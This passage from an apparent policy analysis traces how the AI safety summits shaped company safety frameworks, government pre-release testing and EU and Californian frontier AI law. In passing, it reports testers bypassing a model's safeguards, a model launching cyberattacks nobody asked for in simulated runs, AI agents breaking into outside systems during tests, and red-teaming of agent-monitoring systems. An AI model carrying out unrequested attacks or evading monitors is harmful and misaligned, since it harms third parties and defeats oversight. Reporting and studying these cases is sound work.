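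The Midas Project judged compliance more strictly. In a press release carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), it said that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every component of their promises. The two groups disagreed about Meta mainly because they used different criteria. Meta had published a framework by the deadline, but a reader could still find parts of the eight promises that the framework did not meet.

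SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, made the most detailed comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

Low scores were to be expected, since nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods, but the immaturity of the AI field explains only part of the shortfall. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The typical company could therefore have tripled its score by copying what its competitors had already put in writing.

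| Area | Median company | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which needs the least new science. The median score for having a senior risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important decisions, including whether to pause.

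Anthropic, the first company to publish, scored highest, and Cohere, which was among those that waited for the deadline, scored lowest. This fits the idea that early publishers took the task more seriously, but two scores are weak evidence, and a company that wrote the first framework voluntarily may have been more careful to begin with. Cohere's framework was hardly worse than having none, but the deadline made it possible for Cohere to claim it had kept a promise with a document that contained no thresholds.

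### Documents and practice

A framework matters only if it changes what a company does, and there is little public evidence of such changes. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, and acknowledged that the companies' practices might differ. A company may test more carefully than its framework requires, or ignore the framework when a release is due.

The best example of a framework in use is Amazon's. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the company's most capable model against the framework's three thresholds, which cover weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The tests used automated benchmarks, expert red teams and studies of how much the model helped people with dangerous tasks. The paper also links its conclusion to promises Amazon made at the Paris summit.

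Within five months, Amazon had used the framework to organise its tests and published an account that outsiders could criticise. But Amazon ran the assessment itself, and had already promised the White House in 2023 to red-team new models and report on them. The framework's most likely contribution was to specify before testing what result should prevent a release. To show a larger effect, we would need a case in which a company delayed or changed a model because the model had reached a threshold in a framework written for Seoul.

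xAI's document and its practice clearly differed for the first six months, because the draft did not apply to the models the company had. The later versions set real limits, but some are not demanding. By 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on a test that puts models under pressure to lie. The draft had given the same dishonesty limit as an example.

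### Without the promise

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would probably have published frameworks by the end of 2025 or early 2026 even without Seoul, because three competitors already had them and lawmakers in Europe and California were moving towards requiring them. The Seoul promise most likely brought Amazon's, Meta's and Microsoft's frameworks forward by six months to a year. xAI finished its framework so late that the summit may have had little to do with it, but the company's rushed draft gave The Midas Project a public deadline to hold it to.

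Some of the smaller developers may not have written frameworks without the promise they made at Seoul. Britain had not asked G42 for its policies in 2023, and G42 had not made the White House commitments, but it still published a framework with all nine of METR's elements a few days before the deadline. It could have had other reasons, such as reassuring foreign governments and business partners, but there is little sign that it would have written the document by then without the promise. Naver and Cohere may also have needed the promise, though they produced less.

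The pressure from the summits seems to have faded after the deadline. Shortly after the Paris summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies. NVIDIA had joined the list by March, when METR (2025) reviewed the frameworks, but no other company had by December. The signatories that missed the Paris deadline had no later one to meet, and France and India had turned the summits to other subjects.

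The companies that had published frameworks kept revising them. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), updated in the month of the New Delhi summit, added thresholds for loss of control and harmful manipulation, and still traced its origin to Seoul. xAI gave a different reason for continuing. Its December 2025 version stated that the framework complied with California's new law on frontier AI, and by June 2026 xAI (2026) was using terms from the EU's code of practice.

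## Government testing of models before release

In May 2023, more than five months before the Bletchley summit opened, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised the British government early access to their models. At the summit, nine companies backed a wider plan for testing by governments. But the only tests before release that TIME could name in January 2025 were of models from the original three companies. The summit therefore seems to have added little to these tests, though Sunak may already have been planning the summit when he asked for access.

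| Date | Step | Companies | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2023 | Tests of GPT-4 and Claude | OpenAI, Anthropic | ARC Evals, a non-profit team |
| May and June 2023 | Promise of "early or priority access" | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | The British government |
| November 2023 | Bletchley statement on testing | The same three and six more | Ten countries and the EU, in principle |
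| August 2024 | Agreements on access before release | OpenAI, Anthropic | The US government |
| September 2026 | Pledges to admit embedded evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI | Outside evaluators |

### Testing without governments

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let ARC Evals, now called METR, test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. The team could not fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on chosen examples, which can bring out abilities that the ordinary version doesn't show. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), published on 17 March, covers this work and similar tests of Anthropic's Claude.

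In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Beth Barnes said she wanted someone to check potentially dangerous systems before companies built them, and certainly before they had access to the internet. The team she led was a long way from being able to do this. METR later said that it had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally expected its results to affect the release, and it did not have enough access for a proper evaluation.

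These tests still show that companies would let outsiders examine unreleased models before any government asked, as long as the companies set the terms. By the time ARC Evals published its first public report, it had announced partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic and was exploring others. This kind of testing would very likely have grown without a summit.

But a non-profit could not have done everything that governments wanted. Six days after the summit ended, Clifford, Sunak's representative for it, told MPs that private companies did not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The UK government had made a similar point about secret knowledge in the institute's founding paper. Clifford also thought OpenAI had been able to spend six months testing GPT-4 because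 it had no significant competitor at the time, and that it would be under much more pressure to release its next model early. These reasons for government testing would have applied without a summit.

### "Early or priority access"

TIME dates the promise to Sunak's Downing Street meeting with the three chief executives on 24 May 2023, although the UK government's joint statement from that day does not mention it. The promise became public on 12 June, when Sunak (2023) announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that the three companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) said it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share. It also warned that, without a legal framework, the companies' close work with the government could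 give them influence over its approach to safety.

Officials also didn't know what kind of access they had agreed to. TIME reported that they had negotiated the wording with the companies but not technical details, such as whether they would get a model's weights, could run it on secure government computers, or would just have a link to a model on the company's servers.

In the following weeks, the government asked for the weights. The companies refused, because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would then want them too. Officials soon realised they could run the tests they had in mind through a chat interface, and dropped the request. They privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. Clifford gave MPs a different impression in November, when he said "we have not asked at this stage for full model weights". He may have been referring only to the negotiations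 then under way. If TIME's account is right, the government learned early that it depended on the companies' goodwill.

It also worried that company staff could watch the tests on their own servers and learn how to make a model hide unsafe behaviour. The two sides compromised. The companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not require testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not enter classified information. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, gave TIME the example of asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. A model that can give detailed laboratory advice on one can probably do so for the other.

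Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that, as a general principle, governments should be able to test a model at least in the form that the public would use. The government would test a chatbot as a chatbot, but it would need the full model if the company planned to release the weights for anyone to download. This was a sensible minimum, but it did not cover what a thief might do with stolen weights. Irving acknowledged that the science was too weak to rule out all risks, so the institute could find dangers but could not certify a model as safe.

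### Was the promise part of the summit?

TIME reports that Sunak invited the three executives to the summit at the same meeting where he obtained the promise. If so, he might have wanted access partly so that his experts would have something to present in November, in which case the summit helped bring about the promise before it took place. The invitation might also have made the executives more willing to agree, since they had a reason to please the host if they hoped to meet world leaders there. There is no direct evidence for either effect.

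A simpler explanation is that the taskforce, which already had its funding, needed access to models to test them. In his June speech, Sunak presented this access as part of Britain's own safety research, and the summit separately as part of its work with other countries. This is weak evidence, since he could have divided a single plan to make the speech clearer.

In the White House commitments of July 2023, the same three companies promised testing by independent experts, not by the government. This suggests that they did not offer this sort of access to every government, though Biden's officials may never have asked for it. The British request seems to have mattered, because the general mood that summer did not produce an equivalent American promise.

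The summit also sped up access less than one might expect. Clifford told MPs on 8 November that the government was still negotiating access agreements with the three companies, and described the documents as hugely complex. Nearly five months after the June speech, the summit had produced a new announcement but no completed agreements. Sunak would probably have obtained the promise without planning a summit, because his taskforce needed it anyway and companies had already opened models to ARC Evals. This conclusion is fairly tentative because the only detailed account of the meeting closely links the promise to the invitation.

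### What Bletchley added

In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Sunak called the outcome "a historic agreement, with governments and AI companies working together to test" models. Donelan later told a UK Parliament committee that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement" on testing before deployment.

In the UK government's statement of the session, participants recognised the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Governments acknowledged an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations took place before and after deployment. But the companies did not explicitly promise to hand over a model, and the statement does not specify how long a test should last or what a company should do if testers found something dangerous.

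Clifford told MPs that the statement showed the companies had agreed to provide access for testing extreme risks. The published text contains no such agreement, though the companies may have agreed to it in the room. The government's press release quoted two chief executives, Hassabis and Amodei, who praised the new institute without mentioning access before release. Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it. There was probably a real understanding that the companies preferred not to put in writing.

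Governments also limited their role mainly to models "developed within their countries". The United States would therefore have the main responsibility for making sure someone tested a model from California. Britain could claim that role for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and France could claim it for Mistral. The statement left other governments free to protect their citizens from models released in their countries. But it gave Britain no special claim on OpenAI or Anthropic, so the June promise was stronger for those companies.

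Perrigo, reporting for TIME from Bletchley, noted that Sunak had not explained how, if at all, the new agreement differed from the June promise. Sunak reportedly said the companies would "deepen" the access they already gave. Clifford called the agreement "a continuation of work that started over the summer" and told MPs the companies could in theory walk away from it the next day.

Most obviously, the summit got six more companies to endorse government testing, bringing the total to nine. Clifford's team had invited the seven companies that made the White House commitments in July and added Mistral, which was known for releasing its models' weights, and Elon Musk's xAI. The White House had therefore already chosen most of the companies.

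It also added more governments, forming a group Clifford called "G7-plus-plus" because it consisted of the G7, the EU, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Officials left China out from the start. Clifford said Chinese and Western companies served separate markets, and such intrusive testing required countries with long-standing security cooperation. The G7 could probably have brought together most of the same governments, though its own code had not given them a role in testing.

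Finally, the summit added a public expectation. In June, the prime minister had mentioned access to models in a speech about technology. After Bletchley, journalists and MPs could ask whether nine named companies were keeping their word, though it was unclear exactly what they had promised.

### Delays and first tests

In February 2024 the institute's chair reported in *Third progress report* that testing had begun (Hogarth 2024). He wrote that companies had agreed to such tests at Bletchley and that the institute was "putting that into practice", but he did not say which models it had tested. The first was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out the same week. Almost a year later, TIME revealed that test and reported that the institute had found no significant new risks.

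*AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relayed a Financial Times report that companies wanted the institute to work faster. They also wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. The Bletchley statement had not answered these questions. They were fair questions, because a company deciding when to launch a product would want to know whether a test might take three days or three months.

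By spring there were signs that access was lagging. The results published in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, shortly before the Seoul summit, were from models already available to the public. Politico reported that some developers had not given the institute access to unreleased models. *Safety first?*, a commentary by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, described the voluntary agreements as fraying and reported that three of the four major developers had not provided the access requested. The commentary probably relied on the Politico story for this, so it should not count as separate confirmation. Its claim is consistent with TIME's later account if Google was the one developer that did provide access.

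MPs responded by using the Bletchley agreement as a standard. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the Commons technology committee asked the government to list the models it had tested and those it could not get access to, and to name any developer that had refused access and explain why. The companies do not seem to have replied that they never agreed to give access, though this would have been an easy defence if they believed it.

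MPs could have made much the same demand of OpenAI and Anthropic using only the June promise, but not of Meta or Microsoft. Naming a company only puts pressure on it if the government is willing to do so, and the government had reasons not to. The technology department did not answer Computer Weekly's questions. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the government, by then under Labour, told the committee that many details were commercially sensitive and could not be published. Another law firm, Wiggin, noted that officials were still working to secure access agreements.

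Access did improve. The AI Safety Institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases, as both companies confirmed when they launched the models. The institute reported "several" such tests. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) gives a total of 16 models, but the institute may have tested many of them only after release. Officials told Hersey that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was world leading, and said they now wanted to work with more companies.

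A year after Bletchley, officials were still naming the three companies that had promised access in May 2023. Models from the six companies that joined later may have been tested in secret. If they weren't, adding those companies had no practical effect in the first year. The summit probably did more for testing by helping to make the institute permanent, because promised access was of little use without people who could use it.

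Public expectation may have influenced Google's later conduct. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and, after campaigners and parliamentarians complained, acknowledged to TIME that it had shared the model with the British institute only after release. Later that year it gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3. The criticism may have helped, but Google could have returned to its earlier practice for other reasons. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, wrote that no rules required developers to share models, but that they had made very public promises the year before.

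In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same access as Google had. The junior minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on testing. More than two years after Bletchley, the public had no way to check whether all the companies were keeping to the agreement.

### The American agreements

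The US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST announced that each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute would also work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. These terms were much clearer than anything the companies had agreed to at Bletchley.

The institute made these agreements directly with the two companies. NIST said in its announcement that the tests would build on Biden's executive order and the voluntary commitments to the White House. It did not mention a summit. The agreements do not seem to be public, so they might contain a reference to a summit, but there is no particular reason to expect one.

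This silence is more informative than usual because American officials had credited Bletchley before. Raimondo had traced the April 2024 memorandum with Britain to her promise at Bletchley, and the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024) also described the memorandum as following through on earlier commitments. If officials had seen the August agreements the same way, they could easily have said so.

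The summit's link to American testing is therefore mostly indirect. It may have helped NIST get an institute that ran its own tests, and it led to the memorandum under which the two institutes worked together. TIME reported that when they jointly tested a version of Claude, it did better than any other model they had tested on software engineering tasks that could speed up AI research, and testers could "routinely" get around its safeguards. Without the summit, an American agency would probably still have sought testing agreements with companies, because Biden's order already made companies report their own test results and officials would have wanted to check them.

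The testing relationship continued after Biden's order was revoked and the institute was renamed. By September 2025, Hersey was describing OpenAI and Anthropic as building "cosier relationships" with the testing bodies. The companies had reasons to cooperate that had little to do with the promise made at the 2023 summit in England. Government testers could find weaknesses that company staff had missed, and cooperation made it easier to argue against compulsory rules.

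### Testing in 2026

By 2026 the summits had turned to other subjects, but government testing before release had become more important. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but the German government at first had no access to the model, even though Germany had also joined the testing session at Bletchley. The plan promised cooperation between governments, but this evidently did not give each of them access. Germany had no institute, while Britain had a team that the companies trusted and three years of experience working with them.

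The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. The Next Web reported that the testers used a version without the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. In 29% of simulated runs, the model carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, compared with 6% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had more access than Clifford's 2023 minimum, which was access to a model in the form that the public would use. It needed the extra access because filters can hide what a model is able to do.

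The institute's findings became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI may have seen them earlier and changed something as a result. But outsiders could not tell whether the test had affected the release, as with the first tests in 2024.

Much of this continued interest comes from models becoming more capable. A government that believes a model could help someone attack a bank or a power station has a strong reason to examine it before release, whether or not a summit is coming. Companies also gain more from the tests as the risks grow, because they cannot lawfully hold much of the secret knowledge the tests require. In November 2023 Clifford had already justified the testing plan by pointing to models that would cost 10 to 100 times as much to train as GPT-4, and the pressure to test such models would have kept growing without Bletchley.

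Security incidents added to this pressure. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The harm occurred while the companies were still developing or evaluating the models, so a check shortly before release would have come too late to prevent it. The suggestion at Bletchley that governments test models early in training never became a commitment at the later summits.

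On 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the company. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. No summit was near, and both companies were under scrutiny because of their incidents. The incidents explain the pledges much better than anything governments had agreed in 2023.

Anthropic had already tried something similar on a small scale. Earlier in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR had also reviewed the company's reports on whether its models might sabotage its work. The team had much closer access than it had been given to GPT-4, and that access grew out of a relationship that began before the first summit.

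The embedded evaluators would not necessarily work for a government, and a company that invites them in can presumably ask them to leave. The pledges also don't show that the summits were irrelevant to the British tests of Mythos and Astra. Alarm at a new model can persuade a government that it needs testers, but hiring them and winning the companies' trust takes time. Britain had begun doing both in 2023, and the Bletchley summit probably helped keep its team together.

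## Frontier AI laws in the EU and US states

Even without the summits, legislation would probably have made the largest AI developers write safety frameworks. The EU's requirements for these companies took effect on 2 August 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. Companies that published frameworks just before the Paris summit were about six months ahead of the EU's requirements and eleven months ahead of California's. But the laws' drafters drew on the companies' own frameworks, so the laws were not fully independent of the summits.

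### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before Bletchley. It regulated AI mainly by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT made that omission look serious. On 11 May 2023, two committees of the European Parliament voted to make developers of foundation models identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and the full Parliament adopted that position in June. The committees voted almost four weeks before Sunak announced his summit, so the summit almost certainly did not prompt their vote.

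The outcome was still undecided when leaders met at Bletchley. Later that November, France, Germany and Italy, which had all attended, argued that developers of these models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Negotiators kept binding duties in the deal they reached on 8 December. The summit could have helped either side, since it drew attention to severe risks but also showed that governments could get promises without a law. No known evidence shows that it decided the matter, and the negotiators had their own deadline, the European elections of June 2024.

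Article 55 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimated that 5 to 15 companies worldwide had such models. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by the European think tank interface, described the Act's rules on general-purpose models as the world's first binding requirements for safety evaluations and systemic risk assessments.

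The Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The safety framework came from the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Independent experts chosen by the EU AI Office drafted the code between October 2024 and July 2025. Article 55 does not mention a framework, so in principle a company could comply by keeping internal records and test reports.

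### What the code asks for

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework. They sort systemic risks into tiers, explain which risks they would accept, and describe the safeguards each tier would need. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. For example, a company that expects its next model to be much better at cyberattacks should give a rough date and describe the security it would need by then.

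Before releasing a model, the company carries out a full risk assessment. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of approving the framework, and reviews the framework at least once a year after release.

The public may see much less, because signatories publish only a summary of the framework, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. At Seoul, companies had promised to publish the frameworks themselves, although they could withhold sensitive details.

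The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories do not build models powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta refused to sign, and none of the best-known Chinese developers is on the list. Companies that have not signed must still obey the AI Act if they offer their models in the EU, and must show compliance in some other way.

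Mistral signed the code but was still missing from METR's list of published frameworks four months after the EU's duties began. It may have given the AI Office a document that outsiders cannot see, or it may have had no model that the safety chapter covered. Its example suggests that EU law alone could have produced frameworks that only regulators would read.

### California, New York and Illinois

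California nearly required company safety frameworks before the Paris summit. In February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models write a "safety and security protocol" and hire outside auditors every year. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts to advise him on frontier AI.

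Wiener tried again on 7 January 2025, when he introduced SB 53, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The experts published their final report in June. In July, Wiener amended the bill to build on their findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) described it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States and as less strict than SB 1047.

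SB 53 places the most requirements on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to a digest by the legislative tracker Plural, such a developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model, share its assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, and report critical safety incidents. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers but, unlike SB 1047, does not require outside audits.

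The framework has legal force, but the company decides much of what goes into it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. When Anthropic loosened its promise to pause in February 2026, California law could require it to be open about the change but not to keep the promise.

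Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought its publication requirements close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois legislators took up a bill on the same subject, SB 315. California's law was the first of its kind, so neither the New York nor the Illinois measure changes the date by which American law would have required a published framework.

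That date was not secure. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Newsom defended California's role partly by pointing to the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal SB 53, but a court or Congress could override the law. If that happened, the EU's rules would be the main legal reason for an American company to keep a safety framework.

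### How much earlier did companies publish?

The dates of these laws give a rough limit on how far the summits could have brought frameworks forward. Let P be the date on which a company published its framework, and C the date on which it would have published without the summits. The summits' effect on timing is then C − P. Nobody knows C, but if a law would have forced the company to publish by date L, then C cannot be later than L, so

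C − P ≤ L − P.

Meta, for instance, published its safety framework on 3 February 2025, 332 days before the duties in California's law began. If that law would have forced Meta to publish anyway, the summits brought the framework forward by at most about 11 months.

| Company | Months before EU duties (2 August 2025) | Months before California's duties (1 January 2026) | Signed the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
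| Anthropic | 22 | 27 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 19 | 24 | Yes |
| Google | 15 | 20 | Yes |
| Magic | Apparently 10 or more | Apparently 15 or more | No |
| Naver | At least 6 | At least 11 | No |
| Meta, G42 | 6 | 11 | No |
| Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft | 6 | 11 | Yes |
| xAI (draft) | 6 | 11 | Safety chapter only |

California's date is the better one to use for published frameworks, because a company could follow the EU code without publishing much. For a company that would have ignored the EU's rules until it could be fined, the relevant European date is August 2026, about 18 months after the Paris summit. The answer for xAI also depends on what counts as a framework. xAI released its finished version 18 days after the EU's duties began and a little over four months before California's did.

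A limit of 11 months fits fairly well with the earlier estimate that Seoul brought the Amazon, Meta and Microsoft frameworks forward by six months to a year. The limit is far too high to be useful for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had their own reasons to publish early.

The 11-month limit does not apply to companies that no law would have forced to publish. G42, Naver and Magic did not sign the EU code, and Magic and Cohere are probably well below California's revenue threshold. If any of these companies would never have published without the Seoul promise, the summit's effect on it could be much larger than 11 months.

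Companies also prepare for laws before they take effect. When they do, the limit still holds, but the summits' effect is smaller. The AI Office held a workshop for model developers on 23 October 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and two drafts of the code were public by Christmas. If Microsoft would have published its safety framework in May 2025 anyway, to be ready for the EU's duties in August, then the Seoul promise brought publication forward by only three months.

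The calculation also assumes that the laws would have arrived on the same dates without the summits. This assumption is safe for the EU, because negotiators had agreed the Act by December 2023 and governments gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. It is less safe for California, where Wiener added the framework duty five months after the Paris summit.

### Traces of Seoul in the EU code

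If legislators copied the frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul, the laws are partly a result of the summits. It would then be wrong to assume that the laws would have had the same effect without the summits.

The best evidence of copying is in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 14 November. The draft asked companies to define a tier at which a risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The Seoul commitments had used "intolerable" for the same purpose six months earlier. The draft also suggested testing a model during training at "every four-fold increase in effective compute", the interval Anthropic had chosen in 2023. The match with Seoul could be a coincidence, since "intolerable" is a common word in risk management, but the match with Anthropic is much harder to explain that way.

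The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published that December, dropped the word and used "unacceptable" risk instead, and the final code has "acceptance criteria". But both versions kept the tiers and the safeguards planned in advance, which are also the core of a company framework.

None of the code's passages on creating a framework mentions Seoul. This is somewhat surprising if Seoul was the main model, because the Act told the drafters to take international approaches into account. In the second draft, they did name the international texts they had used to decide which risks to cover, including the G7's Hiroshima code and the interim version of Bengio's report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. In the final code, they also named the international network of institutes, launched at Seoul, as a possible source of information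 about risks. The code therefore shows some influence from the summits, though more clearly in its treatment of risks than in its passages on the framework.

Some of the same people worked on the code and the international report. Bengio chaired one of the code's working groups while leading the report. Marietje Schaake, who chaired another group, and Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair, contributed to Bengio and colleagues' November 2025 update to the report. The drafters must have known what had happened at the summits, but they would also have known about Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks.

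The drafters acknowledged companies' influence more openly. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that "industry best practice" and developers' experience continued to inform the drafting. The final code defines best practice as whatever developers of these models accept as the best available method. If most of them voluntarily adopt a new test, it can become part of the standard the code sets for the rest.

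Companies also had a direct say in the drafting. The IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, complained that developers "obtained important concessions". Industry groups, however, mostly found the code too restrictive. If Benifei was right, some of the code's commitments may require little of companies beyond what they already did.

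The drafters probably borrowed other parts of the code from older industries and existing EU law, since the typical company framework did not contain them. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks had no senior risk officer or internal audit. The code describes both as part of a standard way to comply, and it bars the executive who monitors risk from also being in charge of research or products. It also sets deadlines for a first report on serious incidents, such as two days if a model is involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

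### What California's legislators relied on

California's borrowing from company frameworks is easier to see. In SB 53's opening findings, legislators wrote that publishing frameworks had already become an industry best practice through the work of major developers, but that not all of them reported enough. They presented the law as a way to make this voluntary practice consistent and compulsory. Stelling and colleagues likewise describe company frameworks as a source for legislation.

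The findings credit the companies, not a summit. The bill's official sponsors were also domestic campaign groups, namely Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project (California Legislature, 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces key elements of SB 53 to the report Newsom commissioned from his experts.

One of those experts, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is a link between the bill and Seoul. Cuéllar, the head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, co-led Newsom's group and had given a statement for the UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments in May 2024. He therefore knew about the commitments when he advised Newsom, but so did most people who worked on frontier AI policy.

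SB 1047 is good evidence that California did not need the Seoul summit to come up with the idea of requiring safety frameworks. Wiener's bill already included a requirement for a written safety protocol three months before companies promised at Seoul to publish their frameworks. He could have taken the idea from Anthropic's and OpenAI's already published frameworks, or from the wider debate about AI safety after the Bletchley summit.

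Seoul may have made such a law easier to pass. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, only four or five companies had published frameworks. By the time Wiener amended SB 53, at least eleven had, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. A legislator could then argue that the bill required large companies to do what most already did, which is a much easier case to make to a governor who has just rejected a stricter bill. Wiener could still have made this argument with only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as examples, but less convincingly.

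On this evidence, the obligation to manage severe risks came largely from legislators' own concerns, especially in the EU, where Parliament's committees had voted for it before Sunak announced the first summit. Legislators took the form of the framework mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose first versions predate the Seoul summit. The Seoul commitments probably supplied a little of the wording of the EU's first draft and made frameworks common enough for California to treat them as normal practice.

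Europe would therefore probably have had a similar code on the same date without Seoul. Without Seoul, California might have passed its law a year or more later, or passed one that dealt only with whistleblowers and incidents. If so, Seoul could have brought frameworks forward by more than 11 months at companies such as Meta, which only California would have required to publish one.

The summits could also have slowed legislation, because a government with voluntary promises from sixteen companies has less need to pass a law. In the UK, Sunak used the institute and the summit to put off regulating. There is little sign of such a delay in the EU or California, where legislators used companies' voluntary practices as a reason to legislate.

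By late 2025, companies had begun to base their safety frameworks on the law. In July, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had suggested that the safety chapter of the EU code might shape expectations worldwide. In August, METR, which had helped to develop the original idea for such frameworks, updated its template for companies, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The template drew primarily on the EU code and secondarily on what companies had already published.
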